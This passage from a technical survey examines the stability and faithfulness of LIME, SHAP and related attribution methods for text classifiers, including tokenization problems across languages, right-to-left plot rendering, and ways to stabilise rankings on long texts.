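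In the experiment from the first section where only the absence of "John" identified the second class, the sentences without the name had an MCWME of about 0.7, compared with about 0 for random attributions. No word in these sentences was a reason for the label, so the copies' attributions must have agreed on something else. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced name had the highest average scores, so at least part of the agreement seems to come from a shared bias toward certain positions.

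Loncour and colleagues also compared two real tasks: separating arXiv abstracts on astrophysics from those on number theory, and separating news from opinion in French press articles.

| | arXiv abstracts | Press articles |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 148 | 339 |
| Language | English | French |
| Model | RoBERTa | CamemBERT |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | About 96% |

Attributions were more stable for the abstracts, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length or language because the datasets also differ in task, model, tokenizer and genre. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the distinctive vocabulary of the two scientific fields, and acknowledge that length and language may also contribute. Comparing the two classes of press articles does not isolate length either, because length varies with the label. In the corpus that Bogaert and colleagues describe,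 opinion articles averaged 705 tokens and news articles 360.

*Explainability and machine learning (for text)* (2025), Loncour's master's thesis, found that length affected stability in synthetic texts. On real tasks, it found no link between stability and difficulty, so the lower accuracy on press articles is a less likely explanation for their unstable attributions. To test the effect of length more cleanly, researchers could cut the same articles to several lengths and train copies of the same model on each version. To test the effect of language, they could translate the articles and use one multilingual model.

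### Disagreement between methods

Two methods can disagree about the same model even when both calculate their scores exactly, as occlusion and Shapley values did for the word "good" in "not very good". If each word added a fixed amount to the output regardless of the other words, both methods would return that amount. Disagreement can therefore reflect how words interact in the model.

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) found that agreement between attribution methods varied greatly with the type of model. They trained DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word in both directions, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. One dataset contained single sentences and the other longer reviews of up to 240 tokens. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between methods. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two approximations of SHAP that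 use the model's internal computations.

| Methods | DistilBERT, sentences | DistilBERT, reviews | BiLSTM, sentences | BiLSTM, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Longer texts did not consistently reduce agreement. LIME and integrated gradients agreed less on reviews than on sentences for DistilBERT, but more for the BiLSTM. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP gave almost unrelated attributions on DistilBERT, although both are meant to approximate Shapley values.

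Kendall's tau can exaggerate disagreement between attribution methods when many scores are close together, so *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends using Pearson's correlation between the scores instead. In one example from Neely and colleagues, nearly all methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01. They also calculated Pearson correlations and report similar results, so the choice of measure does not explain all of the disagreement.

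Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) coined the phrase "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate survey, they asked researchers and practitioners how they resolve such disagreements. In 86% of responses, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

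Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on an LSTM, a relative of the BiLSTM, that classified news texts averaging about 44 words. For most pairs of methods, the two rankings had the same word in less than 10% of the top 11 positions. They interpret this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, which overstates the disagreement. If two lists contain the same 11 words in the same order, except that one list puts the other's last word first, no word has the same rank in both and the measure is zero.

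They ran LIME and KernelSHAP until the results settled, or with many more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, though it may still contribute. Yang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's rankings were still noisy with 2,000 samples, and such noise limits how well a method can agree with any other.

Some researchers have treated agreement with other methods as evidence that a method is valid. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights are not explanations, partly because they correlated weakly with other attributions. Neely and colleagues object that this assumes a single correct ranking. Methods may also agree because they share a design. In Neely and colleagues' DistilBERT results on film reviews, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agreed most closely, but Grad-SHAP is built on integrated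 gradients, so an error in one is likely to appear in the other.

Methods with different designs can also share errors. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites work by Camburu and colleagues in which both LIME and SHAP tended to give the top rank to a token that contributed nothing. The discriminatory models built by Slack and colleagues could also make LIME and SHAP agree on a misleading attribution.

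Agreement among most methods is not reliable evidence that they are right either. Kamp and colleagues found in their random-label experiments that the method whose position bias differed most from the others was also the most biased in all six combinations of model and dataset. They cautiously suggest that outlying methods are more likely to be unreliable. But if most methods rank every position first about equally often, a method that strongly favours one position will almost inevitably differ most from the rest.

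*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends several checks before concluding that two methods disagree. Both methods should explain the same output, score the same units (such as words or tokens) and represent missing words in the same way. The paper also recommends comparing their scores with those from a run with many more samples. Any disagreement that remains is real, but it does not show which ranking is right.

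Checking whether an attribution is correct requires a case in which the reason for the prediction is known, as with "John". The survey describes a test by Bastings and colleagues that adds words that reveal the label to the training data, confirms that the model uses them, and then checks whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. Passing this test is better evidence that a method is correct than agreement with another method, although finding one decisive word is easier than ranking the many weak influences in a long document.

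## How language and script change an attribution

Software must divide a text into features before an attribution method can score them, and then display each feature next to its score. Most of this software is designed for English, which has spaces between words and is written from left to right. In other languages, it may score fragments that mean nothing to a reader, or display correct scores beside scrambled labels.

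### Splitting text into words

By default, LIME splits text with the regular expression `\W+`, which matches anything except letters, digits and underscores. Chinese has no spaces between words, so LIME can split it only at punctuation. Hindi has spaces, but most of its vowels are combining marks attached to consonants. Unicode does not class these marks as letters, so LIME splits words at them. Thai has both problems, because it has no spaces between words and its tone marks and some of its vowels are combining marks.

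| Language | Text | Meaning | Features under LIME's default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 汤是凉的，服务员很粗鲁，但蛋糕很棒。 | The soup was cold, the waiter was rude, but the cake was excellent. | 汤是凉的 / 服务员很粗鲁 / 但蛋糕很棒 |
| Thai | อาหารไม่อร่อย | The food isn't tasty. | อาหารไม / อร / อย |
| Hindi | खाना अच्छा नहीं था | The food was not good. | ख / न / अच / छ / नह / थ |

LIME gives each clause of the Chinese review a single score, so a user can't tell whether "waiter" or "rude" influenced the classifier. A sentence without internal punctuation is a single feature, which LIME can only compare with an empty text. LIME will probably rank so few features the same way on every run, so high rerun stability can be a sign of bad splitting.

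The first Thai feature combines "food" with most of the word for "not", and the word for "tasty" is split in two. In the Hindi sentence, LIME cuts "food" (खाना) into the consonants ख and न and scores each separately, so the whole word has no score of its own. When LIME deletes a consonant, its vowel sign stays in the masked sample and attaches to whatever letter now comes before it.

Persian has a milder version of the problem. Many of its verbs contain an invisible character that stops two letters from joining, and Python treats this character as a gap too. Arabic and Hebrew words are also split if the text includes marks for short vowels, but most everyday text omits these marks.

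Other tools have similar defaults. The explanation library DIANNA passes the same `\W+` to LIME, as its *Source code for lime_text* shows. Burger and colleagues used the ELI5 library, and the word counter in its tutorial *black box text classifiers* also defines words by Python's word characters.

The classifier itself may have the same fault. The standard word counter in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, also drops one-character words by default, so it would keep only two parts of the Hindi sentence: अच, the start of "good", and नह, the start of "not". A faithful attribution for such a classifier would divide all the credit between these two fragments. Changing LIME's splitting rule would not fix this, because the classifier never receives the complete words.

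### Supplying a better splitter

LIME also accepts a function that takes a text and returns a list of words. For Hindi, splitting at spaces and punctuation is enough. Chinese and Thai need a word segmenter, such as jieba for Chinese or PyThaiNLP for Thai, which finds word boundaries with a dictionary or a trained model. A segmenter would typically divide the Chinese review into 11 words, 10 of them distinct. Different segmenters sometimes divide the same text differently. For example, 服务员 ("waiter") could be one word or two, so two users may rank different features for the same text. LIME can also treat every character as a feature, which gives 18 features for this review, including the punctuation marks.

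Deleting words causes a further problem in Chinese because no space remains where the word was. In 这家店的面很好吃 ("this shop's noodles are tasty"), deleting the particle 的 puts 店 ("shop") directly before 面 ("noodles"), which forms 店面 ("shop premises"). The particle's score then includes the effect of losing the word "noodles". Scoring each position separately avoids this because LIME puts a placeholder where the word was. The default placeholder, "UNKWORDZ", is odd in a Chinese text, but users can choose another.

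These settings are easy to get wrong. In a question on the Japanese programming forum teratail, a user applies LIME to a classifier's prediction for the sentence あなたの年齢をお答えください ("please tell us your age"). LIME's default splitting rule would treat this sentence as one feature, so the user correctly supplies a Japanese tokenizer. The code also sets a placeholder for removed words, but it leaves LIME in its default mode, which ignores the placeholder and deletes the words.

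A splitter must return strings that occur in the text, or LIME cannot find and delete them. Subword tokenizers often add symbols to their pieces, so their raw output may not match the text. The explanation library ferret avoids this by running LIME on the model's own tokens. Ferret's features therefore depend on the tokenizer, and the same model and text can have three features in one tool and twenty in another.

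### Fertility and the number of features

Tokenizers split rare words into pieces called subword tokens. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a set of measures for tokenizers, computes fertility for each text and then averages over the texts.

The Spanish sentence "El producto llegó con defectos y un olor muy desagradable" means "The product arrived with defects and a very unpleasant smell". The tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, splits "defectos" into "def", "ecto" and "s", and "desagradable" into "desa", "grada" and "ble". If it keeps the other eight words whole, the ten words become 14 tokens, a fertility of 1.4 tokens per word. A Spanish BERT model's tokenizer keeps both words whole, so its fertility is 1.0 under the same assumption.

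Both splits come from *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024), which also measures fertility on three datasets per language. XLM-R in the table is a multilingual version of RoBERTa.

| Language | Monolingual BERT | mBERT | Monolingual RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
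| Spanish | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| French | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.34 | 1.53 |
| Hindi | 1.55 | 1.91 | 3.67 | 1.52 |

Multilingual tokenizers usually split more words than monolingual ones because their vocabulary has to cover about a hundred languages. The Hindi RoBERTa model is an exception. Its tokenizer was made for Hindi but produces more than twice as many tokens per word as XLM-R's, probably because of the same confusion about vowel signs. RoBERTa-type tokenizers usually separate letters from other characters before they build their vocabulary, and that step would cut the four-word Hindi sentence above into at least 12 tokens. Zhao and Aletras leave Chinese out of their fertility analysis because it is written without spaces, so its fertility depends on the segmenter used to count the words.

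Higher fertility means more features for any method that scores tokens. A 100-word text would have about 112 tokens with the English RoBERTa model and 367 with the Hindi one. With 2,000 samples, the simplified formula from the section on SHAP gives a standard error for a token's score that is slightly smaller than the average score for the English text and more than three times the average for the Hindi text. Adding up the token scores within each word narrows this gap, but the error relative to the average word score is still about twice as large in Hindi.

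High fertility also limits how much text a model can process. Many BERT-type models accept at most 512 tokens, which is about 455 words at a fertility of 1.12 but only 140 at 3.67. Words beyond the limit don't affect the prediction.

Rankings should vary more between runs in high-fertility languages, but this is inferred from how sampling works, and these calculations don't measure it. The inference applies to KernelSHAP with a fixed number of samples, and to LIME when it scores tokens, as in ferret. It doesn't apply to LIME's default features, which don't depend on the tokenizer and may be fewer in Chinese than in English. It also assumes that the residuals are of similar size in both languages, which might not be true.

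A direct test would be to explain one multilingual model's predictions ten times per text, using the same texts in several translations, and compare the overlap in top words between runs with the overlap expected by chance. Running the test once with tokens as features and once with whole words would separate the effect of fertility (the number of tokens per word) from other differences between the languages.

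### Turning token scores into word scores

Readers want scores for words, so software often combines the scores of each word's tokens. It can add them, average them or take the largest, and the choice can change how the words rank. The effect is greatest in languages such as Turkish and Finnish, which express in one word what English expresses in several.

The table uses three words from an imaginary negative restaurant review in Turkish. The splits and scores are also invented. Positive scores support the label "negative".

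| Word | Token scores | Sum | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soğuk ("cold") | soğuk 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.20 |
| beğenmedim ("I did not like it") | beğen −0.10, me 0.30, dim 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 | **0.30** |
| garsonlarınızdan ("from your waiters") | garson 0.07, lar 0.07, ınız 0.07, dan 0.07 | **0.28** | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Each rule puts a different word first. The sum favours words with many tokens, since four weak tokens can outrank one strong one. The average favours words with few tokens, so it places "beğenmedim" far below "soğuk" even though the middle token of "beğenmedim", which carries the negation, has the highest score in the table. Taking the largest score also favours words with many tokens, because one of several noisy scores is likely to be high by chance. It ignores evidence in the opposite direction, such as the −0.10 for "beğen" ("like").

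The rule for combining token scores into a word score also affects rerun stability. If the token scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the two highest-scoring words swap places in about 22% of single runs under the sum, because adding token scores also adds their errors. Under the average or the largest score, the top word almost never changes. This difference in stability doesn't show which ranking is right, and a study that switches from sums to averages could report better stability without any change in the attributions.

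For Shapley values and integrated gradients, summing a word's token scores is usually best because it preserves the total effect that these methods divide among the tokens. Another option is to mask whole words from the start, which also reduces the number of features. The two approaches can give different results. In the section on SHAP, the scores of "very" and "good" in "not very good" added up to −0.12, while treating the pair as one unit gave −0.13. The gap can be larger when the parts of a word interact strongly, as a verb and its negative suffix do.

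Even perfect word scores are hard to compare between languages. "I did not like it" can fill all five places in a top-five list, but its Turkish equivalent, "beğenmedim", can fill only one. The same top-k overlap therefore covers different amounts of meaning in English and Turkish.

### Faithfulness in multilingual models

Zhao and Aletras tested whether attributions are equally faithful for monolingual and multilingual models. They compared mBERT with monolingual BERT models, and XLM-R with monolingual RoBERTa models, on three tasks in each of five languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. The five attribution methods were attention weights, attention weights scaled by their gradients, the input multiplied by its gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a neutral input. None of these methods samples at random, so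 the study provides no evidence about how much attributions vary between reruns.

They used two erasure tests. Let p(x) be the model's probability for its predicted label, r the highest-scoring tokens and x∖r the rest of the text:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖r))

If the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.80 for the top tokens alone and 0.30 for the rest, sufficiency is 0.90 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. Higher values are better for both. Zhao and Aletras averaged the results for the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (1%, 5% and 10% for long texts). They adjusted them for the model's output on an all-zero input and divided them by the result for random scores, so a final value of 1 is no better than chance.

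The table gives the value for the multilingual model minus the value for the monolingual one, averaged over methods and tasks.

| Language | mBERT, sufficiency | mBERT, comprehensiveness | XLM-R, sufficiency | XLM-R, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
| Chinese | 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| French | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.19 | −0.46 |
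| Hindi | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.23 |

Attributions were less faithful for XLM-R than for the monolingual RoBERTa models, but mostly more faithful for mBERT than for the monolingual BERT models. Whether a model is multilingual therefore doesn't alone predict how faithful its attributions are, and neither does its accuracy. On the French tasks, XLM-R was more accurate than French RoBERTa (85.1% against 82.2%) but scored lower on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (1.06 against 1.51).

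The differences almost disappeared when Zhao and Aletras used "soft" versions of the tests, which disturb every token in proportion to its score instead of deleting some and keeping others. They suspect that the fixed cut-offs bias the ordinary tests. Subword tokens are a plausible cause of this bias. Deleting "ecto" from "defectos" leaves "def" and "s", which may be enough for a model to identify the word, so its output changes little even if the attribution correctly ranked the token first.

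### Size or tokenizer

One of the two explanations Zhao and Aletras consider for the opposite results is model size. XLM-R has at least 2.2 times as many parameters as the monolingual RoBERTa models, and mBERT has at least 1.3 times as many as the monolingual BERT models. But most of the difference comes from the multilingual models' larger vocabularies. Of XLM-R's 278 million parameters, 192 million are for its vocabulary, with 768 for each of 250,000 tokens. The remaining 86 million, which process the tokens, are about as many as the English RoBERTa model has outside its vocabulary.

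A larger version of XLM-R, with twice as many layers, is a better test of the effect of size. It trailed the monolingual models by 0.19 in sufficiency, up from 0.10 for the smaller version, but by 0.20 in comprehensiveness, down from 0.23. In English, attributions from the large version of BERT were also less faithful than those from the standard version in most comparisons, though not with integrated gradients. Size may affect faithfulness, but the evidence is mixed.

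The other explanation is the tokenizer. In English, Spanish and French, XLM-R's fertility is 0.12 to 0.20 higher than that of the monolingual RoBERTa models, while mBERT's is less than 0.09 higher than that of the monolingual BERT models. Across these comparisons, the difference in fertility correlated with the difference in faithfulness at −0.86 for sufficiency and −0.91 for comprehensiveness.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because they come from only six points. Three belong to mBERT and three to XLM-R, so any other difference between the two model families would produce a similar pattern. The XLM-R faithfulness figures used here also match those of its large version, which mixes the effects of model size and tokenization. Using the standard version gives similar correlations of about −0.83 and −0.94.

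The Hindi results contradict the tokenizer explanation. XLM-R produces fewer than half as many tokens per Hindi word as Hindi RoBERTa, so by that explanation its attributions should be clearly more faithful, but the two models barely differed. Zhao and Aletras excluded Hindi from the correlation partly because they saw no substantial difference in faithfulness between the models, which removed the one language that would have weakened the result.

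Their best evidence comes from changing the tokenizer directly. They gave XLM-R the tokenizer of French RoBERTa and built the new token representations from those of tokens that the two vocabularies share. They also tested an English RoBERTa model that other researchers had adapted to French in a similar way.

| Model | Tokenizer | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.24 | 1.51 |
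| English RoBERTa adapted to French | French | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| XLM-R adapted to French | French | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| XLM-R | Multilingual | 1.05 | 1.06 |

Replacing the tokenizer closed about 70% of the gap between XLM-R and French RoBERTa on both measures. This supports the tokenizer explanation much more strongly than the correlation does, although the change also replaced the token representations, and Zhao and Aletras tried it only in French. The result does not show whether the attributions became more faithful or the erasure tests became easier to pass once words were split into fewer pieces.

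Two features of the study limit its use for choosing a model. Zhao and Aletras trained each model with three seeds and explained only the best of the three. Retrained copies of a model can have very different attributions, as the previous section showed, so some of the gap for any one language may come from retraining. Most of their texts were also short. The longest non-English texts, from a Chinese keyword-matching task, averaged 266 tokens. On that task, comprehensiveness was between 0.90 and 1.03 for every method on the four standard-size models, so deleting the top tokens had about the same effect as deleting random ones.

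The multilingual models also tended to rank pronouns, prepositions and articles higher, while the monolingual ones tended to rank nouns and adjectives higher. Zhao and Aletras report this from examples and did not count how often it happened. If it holds generally, users would find the multilingual models' attributions less convincing even if they were just as faithful.

### Drawing right-to-left scripts

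Readers cannot use correct attribution scores if they cannot read the words beside them. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examines SHAP and LIME plots in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are all written from right to left. The illegible text comes from Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the plots, so the attribution values are not affected.

Zia and Malik describe three ways that attribution plots can fail on right-to-left text. The letters may appear in reverse order. In the Arabic script, which Urdu and Persian also use, letters change shape and join their neighbours, but the plots may show them separately. The layout also still runs from left to right, with the labels on the left, where right-to-left readers look last. Hebrew letters don't join, so Hebrew shows the effect of reversed order without the effect of broken letter shapes.

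To measure the damage, they trained simple classifiers of hateful or offensive posts and took 200 words per language from the highest-ranked features. They drew each word as a plot label, had the text-recognition program Tesseract read it, and calculated the character error rate. This is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn Tesseract's output into the original word, divided by the length of the original word. A rate of 0 means that Tesseract recovered every word exactly.

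Zia and Malik repeated the test with Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026 with a new system for drawing text. The "workaround" in the table is a common fix that replaces letters with their joined forms and reverses their order before plotting. SHAP-RTL is Zia and Malik's own package, which draws each label as an image.

| Language | Default, 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
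|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

With the older version, Tesseract could not read the default labels in any of the four languages. The workaround fixed the labels in three languages but not in Urdu. Urdu is commonly written in a sloping style called Nastaliq, and the Nastaliq font in the test lacks the special joined characters that the workaround inserts, so most of them were missing from the plot.

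Upgrading Matplotlib fixes the default plots but breaks the workaround in every language, because the new version reverses text that the workaround has already reversed. Someone who used the workaround to fix their Arabic plots in 2025 could find them scrambled after a routine update, with no error message, and would need to remove the workaround.

The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew mostly reflect Tesseract's limits, because even on larger, correctly drawn words its error rate was 0.374 for Urdu and 0.236 for Hebrew. The test can therefore show that the Urdu labels improved greatly, but it can't show that they have no faults.

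No people took part, and a program's errors are an imperfect guide to what a person can read. If a plot printed "rude" as "edur", the character error rate would be 1, yet an English reader could work out the word with some effort. Zia and Malik describe the default Hebrew labels in one plot as readable but in the wrong direction, although the error rate for Hebrew was 0.842. Broken Arabic or Urdu letters may be harder to decode than reversed Hebrew ones, but only a test with native readers could show how much harder.

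With Matplotlib 3.11.0, SHAP-RTL has almost the same error rates as the default. Its remaining advantages are that it works with both versions and chooses a suitable font, which Matplotlib does not do for Urdu. The test did not measure the benefit of font choice because every condition used a suitable font. Screen readers and search functions can't read SHAP-RTL's labels because they are stored as images. LIME can also produce its explanation as a web page, where the browser orders and joins the letters. This display should avoid the first two failures, but Zia and Malik did not test it.

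Neither the new Matplotlib nor SHAP-RTL corrects the left-to-right layout, and neither can repair a label that contains only part of a word. Zia and Malik note that part of a word in the Arabic script has no valid form on its own, because the shapes of its letters depend on the missing letters next to them. Plots of text in this script therefore need whole words as features, or token scores already combined into word scores.

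## Ways to make attributions on long texts more stable

Using more masked samples is the most direct way to make reruns of LIME or SHAP agree, but it reduces only sampling error. Other methods use each sample more efficiently, mask whole sentences, predict the scores with a trained model, or replace the masked texts with fluent ones. Some make a ranking repeatable without making it more accurate.

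### More samples and when to stop

A text needs more samples when its scores are closer together. In the simplified calculation for LIME, the standard error of a score is 2σ/√n. With σ = 0.1, two words whose scores differ by 0.02 are ranked correctly in 95% of runs if n is about 540. A difference of 0.002 requires 54,000 samples, and a difference of 0.0002 requires 5.4 million.

Users don't know these differences in advance, but a stopping rule can find a suitable number:

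1. Choose k and the overlap to aim for, such as the same top five words in every run.
2. Run the method five times with different seeds and 1,000 samples each.
3. If the runs agree too little, double the number of samples and run the method five more times with new seeds.
4. Stop when the runs reach the chosen overlap or the number of samples reaches a fixed limit. Then average the scores of the last five runs.

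Reaching 8,000 samples this way takes 75,000 model evaluations. Averaging the last five attribution runs gives about the same precision as one run with 40,000 samples.

Near ties can make the rule stop too early. If the words at ranks 5 and 6 have exactly the same true score, two runs still agree on the top five about half the time, and five runs agree about one time in 16. Each doubling of the sample count adds another chance of stopping by luck, and over eight rounds, from 1,000 to 128,000 samples, the total chance reaches about 40%. Repeating the final round with new seeds would catch most of these early stops.

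In *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2025) used a rule of this kind. They trained a classifier to recognise sentences that impose a legal obligation, and explained 300 of its predictions with LIME. For each sentence, they increased the number of masked samples until the attributions were stable over several runs. They then found which words appeared most often among the three highest-scoring words of correctly classified sentences.

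The researchers give neither the final number of samples nor their criterion for "stable", so a reader can't tell how reliably the third word in a sentence ranked above the fourth. This matters less for their purpose than for explaining a single decision, because random errors partly average out in a count over many sentences. The case is also weak evidence that such a rule is practical for long texts. The legal acts averaged 4,000 words, but LIME explained one sentence at a time, and even so computing time limited the researchers to 300 of about 1,450 test sentences.

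More samples don't change the kernel width, the masking rule or the trained model, so any variation from those sources remains.

### Getting more from each sample

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, replace the reruns with a statistical test inside a single run. S-LIME adds features to the surrogate model one at a time, always taking the one that correlates most strongly with what the surrogate does not yet explain. Before adding it, S-LIME tests whether the runner-up could overtake it if the samples were drawn again. If the lead is not significant, the number of samples rises from n to

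n′ = n · (z_α / z)²

where z is the lead in standard errors and z_α is the lead that the test requires. At the 5% level, z_α is 1.64. A lead of one standard error with 1,000 samples therefore calls for about 2,700 samples, and a lead of a tenth of a standard error calls for about 270,000. Since two features may be exactly tied, the user also sets an upper limit.

The table gives the average Jaccard index between 20 runs on the same prediction.

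| Prediction | Features | LIME, top 1 | S-LIME, top 1 | LIME, top 5 | S-LIME, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 30 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, one patient | 600 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, another patient | 600 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

None of these data are text, but the sepsis records have as many features as a long document has words. The improvement mostly shows the value of more samples, since LIME had 1,000 while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer data and 100,000 for sepsis. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the two methods with the same number of samples. Their test also compares only the two leading candidates at each step. In a text with a dozen words of nearly equal importance, any of the others might also overtake the leader. They describe a stricter version that tests all candidates, but did not use it in their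 experiments.

*GLIME* (2023) traces LIME's slow convergence to its sample weights. LIME draws many samples far from the original input and then gives them little weight. A variant, GLIME-Binomial, draws nearby samples more often and approaches the same scores as LIME with fewer samples.

How much this helps depends on how uneven the weights are. By a standard approximation, a set of samples with weights π is equivalent to (Σπ)²/Σπ² equally weighted samples. For LIME's text sampler at the default kernel width, 5,000 samples are equivalent to about 3,300, so equal weights would reduce the error by only about a fifth. *GLIME* makes a much stronger theoretical case against LIME, based on a guarantee whose required sample size grows more than 16-fold with each added feature. But that guarantee assumes that LIME keeps each feature with a probability of one half, and LIME's text sampler does not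 sample that way.

In *BayLIME* (2020), Zhao, Huang and colleagues combine the new samples with a prior estimate of each score. In the simplest case, the result is

score = λ/(λ + m) · prior + m/(λ + m) · new estimate

where λ is the number of samples that the prior is worth and m is the effective number of new ones. If the two are equal, the variation between runs halves. But a prior that is 0.10 too high then raises the score by 0.05 in every run. With no new samples at all, every run would simply return the prior.

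Zhao and colleagues tested BayLIME on tabular data and images. Without an informative prior, it was no more consistent than LIME. With priors taken from earlier explanations of similar cases, its reruns agreed more closely. A separate test used images with a hidden trigger that caused a wrong label. The overlap between the highlighted area and the trigger rose only from 0.385 to 0.406 for one type of attack and from 0.599 to 0.637 for another. They acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". Good priors would be hard to find for long texts, because the influence of a word such as "good" depends on the words around it.

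*OptiLIME* (2020) describes a method that avoids random sampling by fitting the surrogate model to existing training examples near the case being explained. The method's explanations are stable, but they may match the original model poorly where there are few such examples. Most long documents probably have few nearby examples, since two long documents rarely share most of their words.

### Sentences instead of words

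Masking whole sentences reduces the number of features. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues compared sentences with tokens on three English datasets.

| Texts | Average words | Average sentences | Combinations of that many sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 232 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Medical abstracts | 184 | 8 | 256 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2,603 | 117 | 1.7 × 10³⁵ |

They ran SHAP with 2,048 masked samples plus two for each feature. That is more than enough to try every combination of ten sentences, which would remove sampling error, but it covers almost none of the combinations for a Wikipedia article. Even the 20 or so sentences of this length that fit within the usual 512-token limit have about a million combinations.

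The next table shows how the Jaccard index of the top 25% of features changed, in percentage points, when the researchers used sentences instead of tokens. Each range covers four BERT-type models. The last column compares a trained model with a copy whose final layers have random weights. Lower overlap is better in that column, because an attribution should depend on what the model learned.

| Texts | Ten reruns of SHAP | Two trainings of the same model | Trained and untrained model |
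|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +62 to +67 | +5 to +22 | −17 to +14 |
| Medical abstracts | +25 to +65 | +9 to +17 | −17 to +2 |
| Wikipedia articles | +12 to +36 | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 |

Reruns agreed more in all 12 cases when the features were sentences instead of tokens. Chance overlap explains little of this gain, because the list of top features grows with the total number of features. The top lists of two random rankings have an average Jaccard index of about 0.14 for a long list of tokens and between 0.14 and 0.20 for ten sentences. The gain was smallest on the Wikipedia articles, as expected from the number of combinations.

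Sentence-level attribution is a good remedy for sampling error. It also made attributions more stable across retraining on the two shorter kinds of text, but less stable with all four models on the Wikipedia articles, the longest texts in the study.

The gain in rerun stability comes from masking whole sentences rather than from reporting scores by sentence. When Zafar and colleagues scored tokens first and then added up the scores within each sentence, reruns agreed less than with individual token scores in eight of the 12 cases, because adding the scores also adds their errors.

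Larger units make an explanation less precise. With BERT and SHAP, researchers had to delete 15% of a film review's tokens to change its label when they deleted individual tokens in order of their scores, but 61% when they deleted whole sentences. For Wikipedia articles, the figures were 38% and 57%. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because deleting a sentence also deletes its neutral words.

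A sentence score can also hide opposing reasons. Suppose a review contains the sentence "The waiter was rude, but the cake was excellent", and "rude" contributes 0.30 to the label "negative" while "excellent" contributes −0.21. If the effects are additive, the sentence scores only 0.09 and ranks below "Parking was difficult", which scores 0.12, so the reader doesn't learn that the lower-ranked sentence contains the strongest reason for the label. Splitting the text into clauses would separate the two reasons here, but would create more features.

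### How annotators worked with words and sentences

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether highlights help people label texts. They recruited crowd workers on the platform Toloka and assigned them to texts with highlighted words, highlighted sentences or no highlights. Each worker labelled 50 texts. The highlights covered the top-ranked 10% of each text, or about one sentence of an average film review.

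| Highlights | Film reviews: correct | Film reviews: seconds per text | Wikipedia: correct | Wikipedia: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 42 | 62% | 46 |
| Words | 80% | 42 | 61% | 63 |
| Sentences | 84% | 42 | 65% | 41 |

Workers were more accurate with sentences than with words on both datasets, and faster on Wikipedia articles. Zafar and colleagues call the advantage significant, but neither difference in accuracy met their threshold of 0.017, which they had set to account for several comparisons. The p-values were 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia.

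The evidence is weaker still because each group had only 12 to 15 workers, judging by the number of answers. The statistical test treats all 50 answers from one worker as independent, which exaggerates the amount of data. The difference in time on Wikipedia articles is large, but workers varied so much that it is only about 1.9 standard errors.

On film reviews, workers did worse with either kind of highlight than with none. Most people can tell whether a review is favourable without help, and a few coloured words may distract them from the rest. The experiment also measured whether workers found the correct label, whereas forward simulation tests whether they can predict the model's output.

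### From large units to small ones

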